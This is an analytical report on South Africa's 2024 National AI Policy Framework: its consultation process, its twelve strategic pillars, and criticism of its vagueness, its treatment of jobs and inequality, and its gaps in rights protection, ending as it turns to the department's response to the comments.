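# South Africa's 2024 National AI Policy Framework: public consultation and critical reception

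## What did the department publish in 2024, and how could the public comment?

The South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework is a short government paper on how South Africa should develop, use and eventually regulate artificial intelligence. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), the national ministry for telecoms and digital policy, released it in August 2024, formally published it that October and took written comments until late November. The department called it a first step towards a national AI policy. It received 32 submissions on the framework, according to its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), the fuller document that followed in April 2026. The minister withdrew that draft 16 days after its publication because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces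 withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

### What the framework contains

The main text of the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* fills 13 numbered pages. The PDF has 24 pages in total, according to Pinsent Masons' *South Africa takes first steps towards AI regulation*, and some of those are blank pages for notes. The framework imposes no duties and sets up no regulator, and Baker McKenzie's *South Africa Advances in AI Innovation with a draft National Policy Framework* (2024) classes it as non-binding. The department planned to turn the framework into a national policy, then use that policy as the basis for new regulations, separate strategies for sectors such as healthcare and finance, and "potentially an AI Act".

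The department spends more than a page on how South African policy-making works in general before it discusses AI. It describes a cycle of formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation. The framework belongs to the formulation phase, in which officials are supposed to collect research, practical experience and the views of citizens. The department calls the quality of stakeholder involvement at every stage the "golden thread" of good policy, a standard by which the 2024 consultation can be judged.

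The analysis at the centre of the paper uses the Futures Triangle, a foresight tool that sorts the forces acting on a problem into three groups:

- The "push of the present" covers pressures to act now. The department lists rapid technical progress abroad, the hope of growth and jobs, demand for AI in services such as health and farming, and the spread of AI rules in other countries.
- The "pull of the future" covers attractive goals: a transformed economy, social equity, sustainable development and leadership in Africa. The department ties these to the National Development Plan, which it describes as picturing a future without poverty, unemployment and "equality". It presumably meant inequality.
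- The "weight of the past" covers what holds the country back, namely unequal access to technology and education, disparities rooted in historical injustice, bureaucratic inertia and outdated law.

The department then considers these forces in pairs. Push and pull are both reasons to have an AI policy. Push and weight conflict, since rapid adoption could leave behind people without a decent internet connection, and the department concludes that the state must invest in basic digital infrastructure. The barriers in the weight group also impede the goals in the pull group, and the department proposes to address this with regulatory reform and spending on education and infrastructure. The triangle therefore gives a rough order of priority, with education and infrastructure first, and the first two strategic pillars follow that order.

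The strategic pillars are the themes under which the department groups its proposals. Each has a one-line aim and a few bullet points.

| Section | Pillar | Example of a proposal | On the contents page? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.1 | Talent and capacity development | AI in curricula from basic to tertiary education | Yes |
| 6.2 | Digital infrastructure | Supercomputing, 4G, 5G and fibre | Yes |
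| 6.3 | Research, development and innovation | Dedicated AI research centres | Yes |
| 6.4 | Public sector implementation | AI in state administration | Yes |
| 6.5 | Ethical AI guidelines | Guidelines in line with human rights principles | Yes |
| 6.6 | Privacy and data protection | Stronger data protection rules | Yes |
| 6.7 | Safety and security | Cybersecurity protocols for AI systems | Yes |
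| 6.8 | Transparency and explainability | Public awareness campaigns | Yes |
| 6.9 | Fairness and mitigating bias | Training data that represent all demographics | Yes |
| 6.10 | Human control of technology | Human oversight of critical AI decisions | No |
| 6.11 | Professional responsibility | A code of conduct for AI professionals | No |
| 6.12 | Cultural and human values | Diverse stakeholders in AI policy-making | No |

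The last column explains why readers disagree about the number of pillars. Fasken's *Disrupt or Conform* (2024), a law-firm bulletin, lists nine, and Pinsent Masons also counted nine. Michalsons, another South African law firm, counted twelve, as does the entry *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026) in the OECD's online register of AI policies. Twelve is the right count, because the contents page stops at 6.9 but the body continues to 6.12. Baker McKenzie ran into the same mismatch in August, numbering nine pillars and then adding three more without numbers. Anyone who prepared comments from the contents page would have missed the pillar on human oversight and the only pillar in which the department undertakes to involve stakeholders in making AI policy.

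### From the planning document to the close of comments

The framework was the DCDT's second AI paper of the year. The department released the first, an AI planning discussion document (the planning document), on 5 April 2024 at an AI summit it hosted for government and the technology sector. Mzekandaba (2024) noted in *South Africa’s draft AI strategy needs more work, say pundits* that the document was dated October 2023. Fasken described a map in it of AI initiatives for 2023 to 2026, the first year of which had ended before the document was released.

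The International Trade Administration's *South Africa Information Technology Country launches draft National AI Strategy*, a US government market note, described the planning document as aiming for a clear, step-by-step roadmap. Several South African lawyers found no such roadmap in it. In BusinessTech's *South Africa's proposed AI plan needs a rework* (2024), Preeta Bhagattjee and Savanna Stephens of the law firm Werksmans said the document looked like a rough draft, with repetition, conflicting provisions and long stretches of material from elsewhere. Lucien Pierce of PPM Attorneys objected that it made nobody responsible for delivery and ignored the government's own Draft National Data and Cloud Policy. He wanted the department to rework it completely before inviting comment. Fin24's *It should be completely reworked* (2024) reported much the same view from experts.

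Other commentators were more positive. Johan Steyn, founder of AIforBusiness.net, told Mzekandaba that the document was impressive but somewhat academic, and he worried that schools could not produce the skills it assumed. Nathan-Ross Adams of Michalsons thought it was "okay as a start" and was glad that the government had finally published something. But he too criticised the lack of any link to the data and cloud policy, and he thought the material was poorly suited to South African conditions.

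The framework is much shorter and plainer, so the department may have listened to the complaints about length and jargon. It did not act on the point that both Pierce and Adams had made, since neither the framework's text nor its reference list mentions the data and cloud policy.

The technology news site TechCentral reported the framework's release on 14 August 2024 and linked to the PDF. According to the department's statement, officials had done "extensive international benchmarking", wanted feedback by e-mail and planned to finish formal stakeholder consultations by the end of September.

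It was less clear how long the public had to comment. Madondo (2024), in the Werksmans briefing *The National AI Policy Framework*, told readers to e-mail two named DCDT officials before the end of September. Baker McKenzie reported that the department had set no deadline for comments, only a period for formal consultations. Pretorius, Ongeso and colleagues (2024), at the law firm Bowmans, wrote that both the manner and the timeline of the process were still unclear, and TechCentral also published this view on 26 August. The three law firms probably interpreted the same release differently because the department attached its September date to the consultations and set no deadline for e-mailed comments.

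The DCDT published the framework again in October, this time formally, but sources disagree on the publication date and the comment deadline. Michalsons gave 16 October for publication and 22 November as the last day for comments. Fasken gave 25 October, with comments due by 17:00 on 29 November. A 25 November report in Engineering News, *Deadline looms for comments on framework that will shape South Africa’s AI policy*, has the same dates as Fasken, and Pinsent Masons also gave 29 November as the deadline.

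No DCDT notice has been found that confirms the publication date or the deadline. The more likely deadline is 29 November, because three sources give it, one of them with the hour, and Engineering News was still reporting it three days after the earlier date had passed. The publication date is less certain. The department may have published on 16 October and then reissued the call with an extra week to respond, which would make all the sources correct, but this is a guess. The DCDT's 2026 draft policy refers to the framework "of August 2024", while the OECD register entry, which South Africa's own contact point added, gives October.

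The second publication appears to be an unrevised reissue of the first. The passages Pinsent Masons quoted from it match those TechCentral quoted in August almost word for word, and the discrepancy between nine and twelve pillars remained.

### The 32 submissions

The figure of 32 comes from the explanatory note to the DCDT's 2026 draft policy, which does not identify the people or organisations that commented. The note also does not specify whether the 32 include comments e-mailed in August and September or only those from the later round. The DCDT does not appear to have released the submissions or a summary of them. The number is therefore hard to interpret, since 32 would be a small response to a national policy if all came from individuals, but submissions from industry bodies, universities and unions could represent many people.

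Mozilla, the non-profit foundation associated with the Firefox browser, posted a short summary of the comments it had sent to the DCDT, but not the submission itself. It said that the department had committed to considering the comments.

Nearly all the other available writing about the framework is commentary addressed to someone other than the department. Law firms wrote their briefings for clients and prospective clients, and Michalsons used its own to offer to draft comments for them. *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, a detailed critique from the digital policy organisation Research ICT Africa, appeared as an article in Tech Policy Press on 29 November 2024, probably the day that comments closed. Such pieces are good evidence of what informed readers thought, and officials may well have read them, but they cannot show what the 32 submissions contained.

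The department ran its next call for comment more carefully. The 2026 notice gave a closing date and hour, a postal address and a dedicated e-mail address. Under its terms, people who commented consented to disclosure of their comments on request, unless they objected on legal grounds. No such rule appears in the accounts of the 2024 call.

### Complaints about procedure

Critics had begun to object to the process well before October, some of them in the opinion pages of the Daily Maverick, a South African news site, on 4 September 2024. One complaint was that the framework was still missing from the DCDT's website on 1 September, more than two weeks after journalists had it. Pretorius and colleagues independently noted the same thing. This is a serious fault in a public consultation, because people who did not follow technology news had no official place to find the text.

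The October publication fixed the access problem. The article *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy* cites a copy on the department's website dated October 2024. Mozilla also complained that the framework "was not made readily accessible to the public", and asked for more public participation in the process, particularly by young people. Its summary is undated, so it is hard to tell whether Mozilla meant the August release or thought the problem had continued after it.

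Critics also pointed out that the framework came without a plan for consultation. It praises stakeholder involvement but contains no timetable, no address for comments and no questions for respondents. The October call added a deadline and e-mail addresses, but accounts of it mention no hearings or workshops. Written comment by e-mail favours organisations with staff to draft it.

Critics are right that the framework named no authors, but this seems to me their weakest complaint, because ministries often publish papers under the department's name alone.

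The corresponding complaint about method has more merit. The department names one method, the Futures Triangle, which is a way of arranging evidence, but does not explain in the text how officials gathered any. Nor does it say whom they consulted or which countries they studied for the "extensive international benchmarking" mentioned in the August statement. Nothing suggests that the October publication changed this.

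The last complaint was that two-thirds of the framework's sources dated from 2020 or earlier. Seven of the twelve items in the reference list (58 per cent) carry such a date. An eighth, Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is dated 2021 but listed as the third edition, which came out more than a decade earlier. Counting it as old gives exactly two-thirds, and the critics were close even without it. Age alone would not discredit a source on the history of South African inequality, for example, but generative AI had changed the subject since 2020, and only one title on the list deals with it. The list also includes no other country's AI strategy, although the department said it had based the paper on international comparison.

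## Was the framework too vague to act on?

Nobody could have carried out the 2024 framework as published, because none of its twelve strategic pillars has a named organisation, a date, a budget or a target. But the department did not mean anyone to carry it out yet, which weakens the criticism that it was too vague to act on. Critics have a better case that it did not give the public something definite to comment on, which it also had to do.

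### One pillar in detail

The Daily Maverick article of September 2024 complained that the framework had no actions, timelines or performance indicators. Pillar 6.3, on research, development and innovation, makes a fair test because the department at least mentions money there. The aim of the pillar, in the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*, is "to advance technological capabilities and drive innovation". Three proposals follow:

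- "Establish dedicated AI research centres."
- "Promote collaborations between academia, industry, and government."
- "Provide financial support and incentives for AI research and startups."

These are actions of a sort, so the article went a little too far on that point. It was right about the rest. An official with the job of delivering pillar 6.3 would still need to know:

- **Who acts.** South Africa has a separate ministry for science and innovation, so the DCDT is not the obvious body to set up research centres. The centres could be state institutes, university units or joint ventures with companies.
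- **By when.** The pillar has no start date, no end date and no order of work.
- **With what money.** There is no amount and no source. "Incentives" could mean grants, cheap loans or tax relief, and tax relief would need the agreement of the National Treasury.
- **How to measure success.** The department could count centres, publications or surviving start-ups, and each measure would favour a different way of spending the money.

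The other eleven pillars would do no better on these four questions.

The department's April planning document was more specific. According to the Mail & Guardian, it ran to 53 pages and had timelines for adopting a plan. Werksmans' *The AI National Policy*, a briefing on that document, highlighted a plan to develop AI regulation between 2025 and 2027. It also said that an AI Expert Advisory Council would work with the department on strategy and that the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa would guide it on implementation. The framework mentions neither the dates nor the two bodies, so a reader of pillar 6.3 cannot tell whether the new research centres would add to the existing institute, absorb it or compete with it.

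The planning document included dates and names, but Werksmans still found it insufficiently "specific or practical". It assigned advisory roles without saying who was responsible for delivery. Experts complained to Fin24 about this omission in April, and the department repeated it in a second paper four months later.

### Responsibility, coordination and funding

Scott Timcke, Zara Schroeder and Drew Haller of Research ICT Africa made the fullest version of this complaint in their Tech Policy Press article. They argued that the framework could do little to guide later work unless it assigned responsibilities and set up a way to coordinate across sectors. The framework's text supports their argument, because its pillars cover school curricula, fibre networks, state administration and a code of conduct for AI professionals, which the DCDT cannot deliver alone. The department expects its planned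 sectoral strategies to encourage coordination between government and private bodies, but it proposes no way to achieve this.

Critics wrote that budgets were already strained and that it was unclear how the state would pay for new structures. This criticism also holds, because the framework includes supercomputers, research centres and public awareness campaigns but gives no costs for them.

They gave another example of vagueness from the talent pillar, where the department proposes to "incorporate AI into the educational curricula". This could mean teaching pupils about AI or using AI to teach them other subjects. The first needs trained teachers and course material, while the second needs devices and a reliable internet connection in the classroom. An education official could not estimate the cost of the proposal without knowing which one the department meant.

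Another of their criticisms is harder to confirm. They said that a proposed "multi-stakeholder platform" lacked details about who would sit on it and how it would make decisions. The framework's main text proposes no such platform. It comes closest with the public-private partnerships in pillar 6.3 and the promise in pillar 6.12 to involve diverse stakeholders. The platform may appear in one of the framework's diagrams, or the critics may have taken it from another document. If it appears in a diagram but isn't explained in the text, the lack of detail is, if anything, worse than they said.

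### Enforcement and open-source AI

Mozilla approved of the framework's human-centred approach and commitment to data privacy, but wanted "clear enforcement mechanisms" for the ethical guidelines. The framework imposes no duties, so there is nothing to enforce yet. The criticism applies better to what the department said it would create later, such as the code of conduct for AI professionals in Pillar 6.11. A code like this can be voluntary, or a professional body can enforce it by striking members off a register. The department did not indicate which it preferred.

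Mozilla also regretted the lack of a concrete commitment to open-source AI, meaning systems whose components anyone may inspect, use and modify. The framework never mentions open source. Under its transparency pillar, users should be able to understand an AI system's processes and decisions, but a company might achieve this with good documentation while keeping the system itself private. Mozilla seems to have been asking for a new policy rather than for missing detail. It develops and campaigns for open-source software, so it had its own reasons to ask. The comment was still useful because it gave the department a specific proposal to accept or reject.

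### Fit with other policies

Several critics said that the department had written the framework without regard to other policies. Mozilla wanted it connected to existing data policies, and the lack of such a connection had already been a key criticism of the planning document. For example, in *South Africa’s AI dilemma*, the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, describes the draft data and cloud policy as including a centralised high-performance computing centre. Pillar 6.2 of the framework calls for "robust supercomputing infrastructure", but it is unclear from the framework whether this is the same facility.

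The critics' case is weaker on the National Development Plan, the government's long-term plan to 2030. Timcke and his co-authors wrote that a reference to it would be helpful, but the framework does refer to it, in its discussion of the "pull of the future". The critics could fairly have called the link thin, because the department takes no target from the plan and links none of the pillars to it.

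Timcke and his co-authors were right about the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, since the framework mentions neither. The African Union published its strategy in July 2024 (DLA Piper, *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), only a month before the framework came out. The department probably had too little time to work through the strategy, but it could have named it then or when the framework was republished in October. UNESCO's member states had adopted their recommendation in 2021. The omissions are awkward in a paper that aims to make South Africa an AI leader in Africa and an influence on global AI ethics. Timcke and his co-authors also suggested alignment with the UN's Global Digital Compact, but governments adopted it only in September 2024, so the August text could not have taken account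 of the final version.

The Institute for Security Studies made the same criticism about UNESCO and the African Union, and added that the department had never gazetted the framework. The missing references were easy to add, and the 2026 draft policy names the data and cloud policy, the National Development Plan, the African Union's strategy and UNESCO's recommendation in its opening pages.

### How the law firms read it

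Law firms produced much of the early writing on the framework, and most of it was descriptive. ITLawCo's *SA National AI Policy Framework*, a commentary from a legal consultancy, is the exception. The table separates praise from criticism.

| Firm | Praise | Criticism or reservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bowmans, in TechCentral | None | Unclear how and when the department would consult |
| Baker McKenzie | "Commendable" human-centric approach | Still at "a very early stage" |
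| Werksmans (Madondo) | None | None |
| Michalsons | In line with global standards; open about inequality and scarce resources | None |
| Fasken | An "honest account" of the country's problems | None |
| Pinsent Masons | None | None |
| ITLawCo | A "robust starting point" | Nine suggested improvements |

Like other critics, ITLawCo wanted a clear implementation roadmap with regular monitoring, alignment with international standards and broader public engagement. Some of its nine suggestions were new, including a socio-economic impact assessment to identify who would gain and lose from the policy, and mandatory ethical audits of AI systems in sensitive areas such as healthcare and law enforcement. It also suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply.

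These law firms advise businesses on compliance, and their client briefings are meant to tell companies what may be coming. The lack of criticism in most of the briefings is therefore poor evidence that the framework had enough detail. Commercial interest does not fully explain the mild tone, because Werksmans had been blunt about the planning document in April. The framework was shorter and tidier than that document, and it had so few specifics that lawyers had little to correct.

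### Does "first step" excuse the missing detail?

The department called the framework a first step, and several readers judged it on those terms. Hypertext's *Choice insights from South Africa’s incoming AI policy* (2024), a technology news report, said the framework set surface-level objectives and called for no specific policies, but concluded that it covered the necessary points "in its broadness" and that the real test would be the actual policy. Sources in the department told Madondo they had intended to set out AI policy only in broad terms.

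The framework's account of policy-making supports this defence. The department puts responsibilities, timelines and performance metrics in an implementation plan, which officials write after Cabinet has approved a policy. Funding and staff come at the same stage. By that account, the Daily Maverick's complaint came two stages early. The Institute for Security Studies contrasted South Africa with Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya, which it credited with clear strategies that had goals, milestones and timelines. That comparison was also a little unfair, because a paper that opens a consultation need not have the detail of a finished strategy.

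But the framework falls short of the standard that the same account sets for the first stage, when, the department wrote, evidence should help to identify "effective options for policy-making". The framework contains no options. For instance, it does not compare having a single AI regulator with leaving each sector to its existing one. The government had chosen the second model by February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). A page on the two models in 2024 would have let the public debate the choice before the government made it, and would have needed no budget or timetable. Timcke and his co-authors made much the same point, writing that it was "not too early" to discuss institutional arrangements and encourage debate between different models.

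Calling the framework a "first step" justifies its lack of budgets and targets, but not its failure to make choices. That argument also becomes less convincing with repetition, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies was still defending "purposefully open-ended" wording in the 2026 draft.

### The worry about too much regulation

Martin van Staden, head of policy at the Free Market Foundation, a South African think tank that campaigns for economic liberalisation, agreed in a May 2025 TechCentral column that the framework was "light on details". But he was more worried about the details that would follow. He expected a white paper of about a hundred pages that would copy the European Union's AI Act.

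Van Staden's argument starts from the framework's reference to aligning with "global AI governance standards". He held that no such standards exist, only foreign ones that other countries find persuasive, and that the department almost certainly meant the EU AI Act. The Act requires "conformity assessments" for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and it applies to foreign companies whose systems are available in Europe. South African developers who want European customers would therefore adapt to EU rules first, and South African regulators would later write similar rules into local law, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect". Van Staden thought Europe's economy could absorb the cost of compliance but South Africa's could not. He preferred to leave matters such as explainability to competition between products, though he welcomed the proposal to use AI in the public service.

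The framework's text only partly supports Van Staden's prediction. It has no risk categories or conformity assessments, and it never mentions the EU. The UNESCO recommendation is also an international standard, so he was wrong to call the EU Act "the only game in town". But the department did raise the possibility of an AI Act, and Werksmans had named the EU law as one source of guidance when describing the planning document's regulatory plans. Andrew Attieh of Pinsent Masons also read the framework as a statement of intent to regulate, and he expected a regime much like data protection or competition law. Van Staden's prediction was reasonable, but it had to be a guess because the department did not name the standards it meant.

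More detail would not have won van Staden over. In *FMF warns of ‘Brussels effect’ as South Africa mirrors EU tech rules*, Musgrave (2025) reported a similar warning from the foundation about technology rules in general. When the much longer draft policy appeared, van Staden (2026) argued in *South Africa’s Restrictive AI Policy Entrenches Stagnation* that the country needed no AI policy to manage risks that might never materialise. Mozilla wanted enforcement and van Staden wanted the market left alone, so a more specific framework could not have satisfied both.

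Not everyone in business shared his view. In a March 2025 statement carried in Africa Business' *Specno calls on Government to work hand-in-hand with industry stakeholders* (2025), the software company Specno called for the policy to be developed faster. Its chairman, Daniel Novitzkas, worried that other African countries were moving ahead, and he wanted the policy to have the "inputs and endorsement" of industry. But the statement came almost four months after comments closed, and it proposed no changes to the pillars.

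No industry body's submission on the 2024 framework appears to be public, though such bodies do sometimes publish their comments, as the technology trade association ACT (2026) did with its letter on the 2026 draft. Apart from Mozilla's own comments, the only 2024 submission with a public account is a set of policy recommendations from students in the IT Society of the University of the Western Cape, who had support from a Mozilla programme. The department had asked the ICT industry in particular for feedback, according to McLeod (2024) in *South Africa publishes national AI policy framework*, so some of the 32 submissions probably came from companies or their associations. It is not known whether they asked for more rules, fewer rules or clearer ones.

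## Did it deal adequately with work, inequality and rights?

The department named most of the social harms that worried its critics but proposed little for the people who would suffer them. The 2024 framework is weakest on work. The department gave job losses as one reason for an AI policy, yet none of the framework's twelve pillars includes help for people who lose their jobs. For each problem, the table compares the wording of the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* with the response in its pillars.

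| Problem | The department's wording | Response in the pillars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job losses | "Job displacement" is among the "potential risks" | None for displaced workers |
| Historical inequality | Disparities "can slow the adoption of AI technologies" | Training data that represent all demographics |
| Digital divide | "Unequal access to technology and education" | AI in curricula; 4G, 5G and fibre |
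| Privacy | The aim is "to safeguard personal information" | Stronger data protection rules; openness about data use |
| Bias | "Biases can unintentionally be amplified in AI systems" | Methods to find and reduce bias; diverse training data |
| Environment | AI should promote "environmental sustainability" | None on AI's own use of energy |

Most critics complained that the department had listed such problems without a mechanism to deal with them. They were right about jobs and historical inequality. The complaint is less fair on bias, where the department's proposals match what some experts wanted. In TechCabal's *Ahead of April review, South Africa's AI policy faces pressure to deliver*, Wendy Rosenberg of Werksmans recommended human oversight, bias evaluation and diverse data. The framework already contained all three, though it did not oblige anyone to adopt them.

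The department mostly treats inequality as an obstacle to AI, and AI as a way to "bridge gaps" in healthcare, education and economic opportunity. It pays much less attention to how AI could widen those gaps, for example by replacing low-paid workers first. The exceptions are the passage on bias and a warning that rapid adoption may conflict with existing inequalities.

### Work

The best case for the framework on jobs is its human-centred approach. Bizcommunity's *SA's AI policy tries to balance unemployment and automation*, a business news article, credited the government with "mindfulness" of job losses, citing the principle that AI should augment human decision-making, the planned industry-specific strategies, and the link to the national goal of lower unemployment.

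But that principle protects human judgement, not jobs. A bank could replace ten loan officers with an AI system and one person who reviews its recommendations, and still follow the pillar on human oversight. The industry strategies could deal with job losses, but the department described their purpose as "innovation and efficiency". The favourable reading is right about the department's intentions, but the pillars do little to support it.

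In their Tech Policy Press article, Timcke and his co-authors asked the department to pay more attention to AI's effect on "labour's bargaining power" as well as on the number of jobs. They did not explain the effect on bargaining power, but Letlhokwa George Mpedi and Tshilidzi Marwala did in the United Nations University's *Balancing Job Security and Collective Rights in an Increasingly Automated World*, an article about automation in general. A strike puts pressure on an employer because the work stops. If machines can keep most of the work going, the strike costs the employer less and the union has less to bargain with. Mpedi and Marwala put official unemployment at 32.1 per cent in 2024, which already leaves many workers in a weak position.

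Timcke and his co-authors also argued that human oversight would not be enough to prevent exploitation, and warned of "digital labor extraction". They did not define the term, which presumably covers low-paid online work, such as labelling training data for foreign companies, where most of the profit goes abroad. The department asked for diverse training data but wrote nothing about the people who prepare it.

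The framework's talent pillar covers school and university curricula, specialised training and partnerships with industry, but contains nothing to persuade graduates to stay in South Africa. Daniel Novitzkas of Specno told TechCabal that the country could lose its AI developers to the United States, Europe and China. The proposed funding for AI research and start-ups comes closest to addressing this, because it might create some jobs worth staying for. Without enough of those jobs, better training could help more people to emigrate.

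Mozilla listed "worker ethics" among possible improvements but gave no detail in its summary. The phrase could mean fair treatment of the workers behind AI systems, which was a gap in the framework, or the ethics of the people who build those systems, for whom the department had already proposed a code of conduct and ethics training.

Labour lawyers Khan and Hagglund (2025) assessed the framework and the Labour Relations Act in *Analysis of the Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Employment Relationships*, published in the Industrial Law Journal. They were concerned about employers' use of sensitive personal data, threats to job security, and bias in hiring, performance assessments and promotions. They compared EU and US legislation and suggested regulation that would leave room for innovation but give clear guidelines to protect employees. The framework has no such guidelines, and its pillars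 do not mention hiring or the monitoring of staff.

The Labour Relations Act already gives some protection to employees replaced by software. Mpedi and Marwala explained that sections 189 and 189A require an employer that cuts jobs for economic, technological or structural reasons to consult, explore alternatives and provide severance pay. But these sections do not guarantee retraining or a new job, and they do not cover independent contractors, who include many online workers. The department could have used the framework to ask whether the Act needed to change, but the framework never mentions the Act.

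No trade union's submission on the framework appears to be public, so it is unknown whether unions asked for measures such as retraining or limits on automation.

### Why coverage is not enough

Timcke and his co-authors accepted that the department wanted wider internet coverage, but said it had neglected the question of whether people could afford a device and enough data. The framework's infrastructure pillar deals only with coverage.

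4G networks already covered 98 per cent of South Africa's population in 2022, according to the *Digital Development Dashboard* of the ITU, the UN telecoms agency, so more 4G masts could help only a small minority. McLeod (2026), in *South Africa's 5G boom is bypassing rural areas*, reported that the newer 5G networks covered only 58 per cent nationally and as little as 7 per cent of rural residents in some provinces.

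Affordability figures based on average income can also mislead. The ITU put the cost of a basic mobile broadband package at 1.8 per cent of national income per head in 2022. Someone with a fifth of that income would have to spend 9 per cent of their own on the same package.

Research ICT Africa has evidence on who gets left out from its After Access surveys, which ask nationally representative samples of people directly about their internet access (Gillwald and Mothobi 2019, *After Access 2018*). Research ICT Africa's *Dominant Operators' Data Prices Remain Static* reports that 47 per cent of South Africans over 15 did not use the internet in the 2018 round. Cost was the obstacle for about half of them, as close to 36 per cent could not afford a device and another 15 per cent found the internet too expensive.

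Access then grew quickly. Research ICT Africa's *Digital inequalities in the post-pandemic recovery* reports that internet use rose from 49 per cent in 2018 to 76 per cent in 2022. The organisation's publications differ by a few percentage points for both years, but all show a large increase.

The reasons for being offline changed too. In the 2022–23 round, which covered at least 1,000 households in each of seven African countries, South Africans without access most often said they did not know how to use the internet. AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), a set of slides on the survey, also lists data costs as the main limit on use among people already online. The critics' argument about affordability therefore holds for existing users, but their own organisation's survey suggests that skills had become the larger barrier for everyone else.

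This finding makes the framework look better in one way, because the department put education first. But AI lessons in schools and universities and specialised AI courses would not teach adults who have never used the internet how to use it. At most, those adults would get a public awareness campaign about AI.

Getting online also does not guarantee an economic benefit. South Africans used the internet mainly for social contact and entertainment, according to Research ICT Africa's *Digital Africa post the Pandemic* (2024). Among microenterprises (businesses with up to ten employees), 65 per cent had a smartphone but only 38 per cent used the internet. AI services for small businesses would not reach most of these companies unless more of them first started using the internet.

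The critics had no detailed remedy for affordability either. They wanted connectivity to become "a fundamental right", but the state would still have to decide who pays. Lower prices can also have side effects. In March 2020 the Competition Commission made the two dominant mobile operators, MTN and Vodacom, cut their prices. Research ICT Africa found that this strengthened them by removing their smaller rivals' price advantage.

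### Control of data and hardware

Timcke and his co-authors raised a similar worry about the AI market. A company with many users can collect more data, use it to improve its product and attract still more users. They wanted the department to encourage start-ups to adopt AI while preventing monopolies. The framework includes financial support for start-ups, but nothing to stop a dominant company from keeping useful data to itself. It proposes common data standards for the public and private sectors, which could make data easier to share but would not require anyone to share it.

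Because companies in the United States, Europe and China control most of the equipment and infrastructure for AI, Timcke and his co-authors suggested trade agreements to secure long-term access to hardware. They warned that a conflict over Taiwan or a shift of production back to the major powers could disrupt supply. Mozilla asked for stronger local infrastructure and competitive markets, to avoid reliance on global companies.

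The basic criticism is fair, because the DCDT proposed supercomputers without considering where the chips would come from or what would happen if supplies stopped. Funding for start-ups would not solve this, because a start-up could spend its grant on computing services from the same foreign companies. However, it was a lot to expect a 13-page paper to cover Taiwan, and the DCDT does not make trade policy alone.

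More computing would also use more electricity. Mozilla asked the department to address AI's environmental impact but again gave no detail. The department presented AI as a tool for sustainable farming, energy management and urban planning, and wanted systems that promote sustainability. It did not mention the energy or water that data centres use, so Mozilla's criticism was correct.

### What would a person harmed by an automated decision gain?

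The framework was non-binding and created no new rights. Any future benefit would have to come from laws based on it, which would add to the protections South Africans already have under the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA).

Section 71 of POPIA restricts decisions that have legal or other substantial effects on a person and rest solely on automated profiling, such as when a bank's software scores a woman's creditworthiness and refuses her a loan with no employee involved. There is an exception for contracts, but a bank that relies on this exception after refusing her request must protect her interests by letting her make representations about the decision and giving her enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so. A separate exception applies where another law or a code of conduct specifies suitable protection.

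Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, found several gaps in this protection:

- If an employee approves the refusal without really considering it, the bank could argue that the decision was not "solely" automated.
- The woman has no explicit right to an explanation of her own refusal, so the bank might give her only a general description of the software.
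- No South African court has interpreted what it means for a decision to affect someone "to a substantial degree".
- It is unclear whether section 71 bans these decisions unless an exception applies, or only lets people object to them.

*Speak now or forever hold your peace* (Polity, 2026) points out that POPIA is weaker than British law, which lets people ask for human intervention. Section 71 of POPIA lets people put their case but does not expressly require a human to reconsider it.

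Two of the framework's pillars could help close these gaps. The department wanted to strengthen data protection rules, but did not say which ones. It also wanted "users and stakeholders" to be able to understand the criteria behind AI decisions. A law requiring this might give the woman a better explanation, provided it counted her as a stakeholder and did not cover only the bank, as the user.

The pillar on human oversight could leave the woman with less protection than before. If a new law required a human in the process but did not define that person's role, banks could add a nominal reviewer and then claim that section 71 no longer applied. Novazi's proposal avoids this by requiring that reviewers reason independently and have the power to override the software, but the department set no such conditions.

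In *Shaping the Future of AI Governance in South Africa*, the lawyer Meintjes (2024) compared the framework with the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in the United States in September 2024. The bill would require independent audits before and after an AI system comes into use, let people appeal against its decisions, and hold both developers and the organisations using their systems responsible. It would also restrict "disparate impact", meaning unjustified harm to a protected group even where nobody intended to discriminate. Meintjes found none of these mechanisms in the framework and recommended adding them.

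She was right about the text, but her comparison makes South Africans look less protected than they are. She compared a policy paper with a bill that was not yet law, and did not discuss section 71 when she wrote that people had no clear way to challenge AI decisions. South Africa's Constitution also prohibits indirect unfair discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. Her strongest recommendation is the independent audit, because the woman refused a loan cannot tell from her own case whether the software treats a whole group unfairly.

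The department promised ethical guidelines in line with "human rights principles", but the framework names neither the Constitution nor POPIA. The 2026 draft policy names both and adds an AI ombudsperson. The 2024 framework also does not mention journalism, elections or disinformation, which media freedom groups might have been expected to raise. No submission on the framework from a human rights organisation, a media freedom group or a university as an institution appears to be public, so it is not known whether any of them raised these topics.

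## What did the department do with the comments?

The DCDT used the comments to help write an 86-page draft policy, but it did not show which comments led to which changes. The draft contains no point-by-point response to the submissions, and no account of the process mentions a separate response. The department replied only through a few public remarks by officials and the text of the draft.

### What officials said before the draft

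The department first replied eleven weeks after comments closed. On 13 February 2025, Dumisani Sondlo, a DCDT official working on the policy, told a technology summit that the department had "the contribution of all stakeholders and the public", according to Tredger (2025), in *SA’s National AI Policy framework under construction but promises much*. This overstated the response, since the department had received 32 submissions. Sondlo added that he would rather people "contest ideas" than take potshots at the government.

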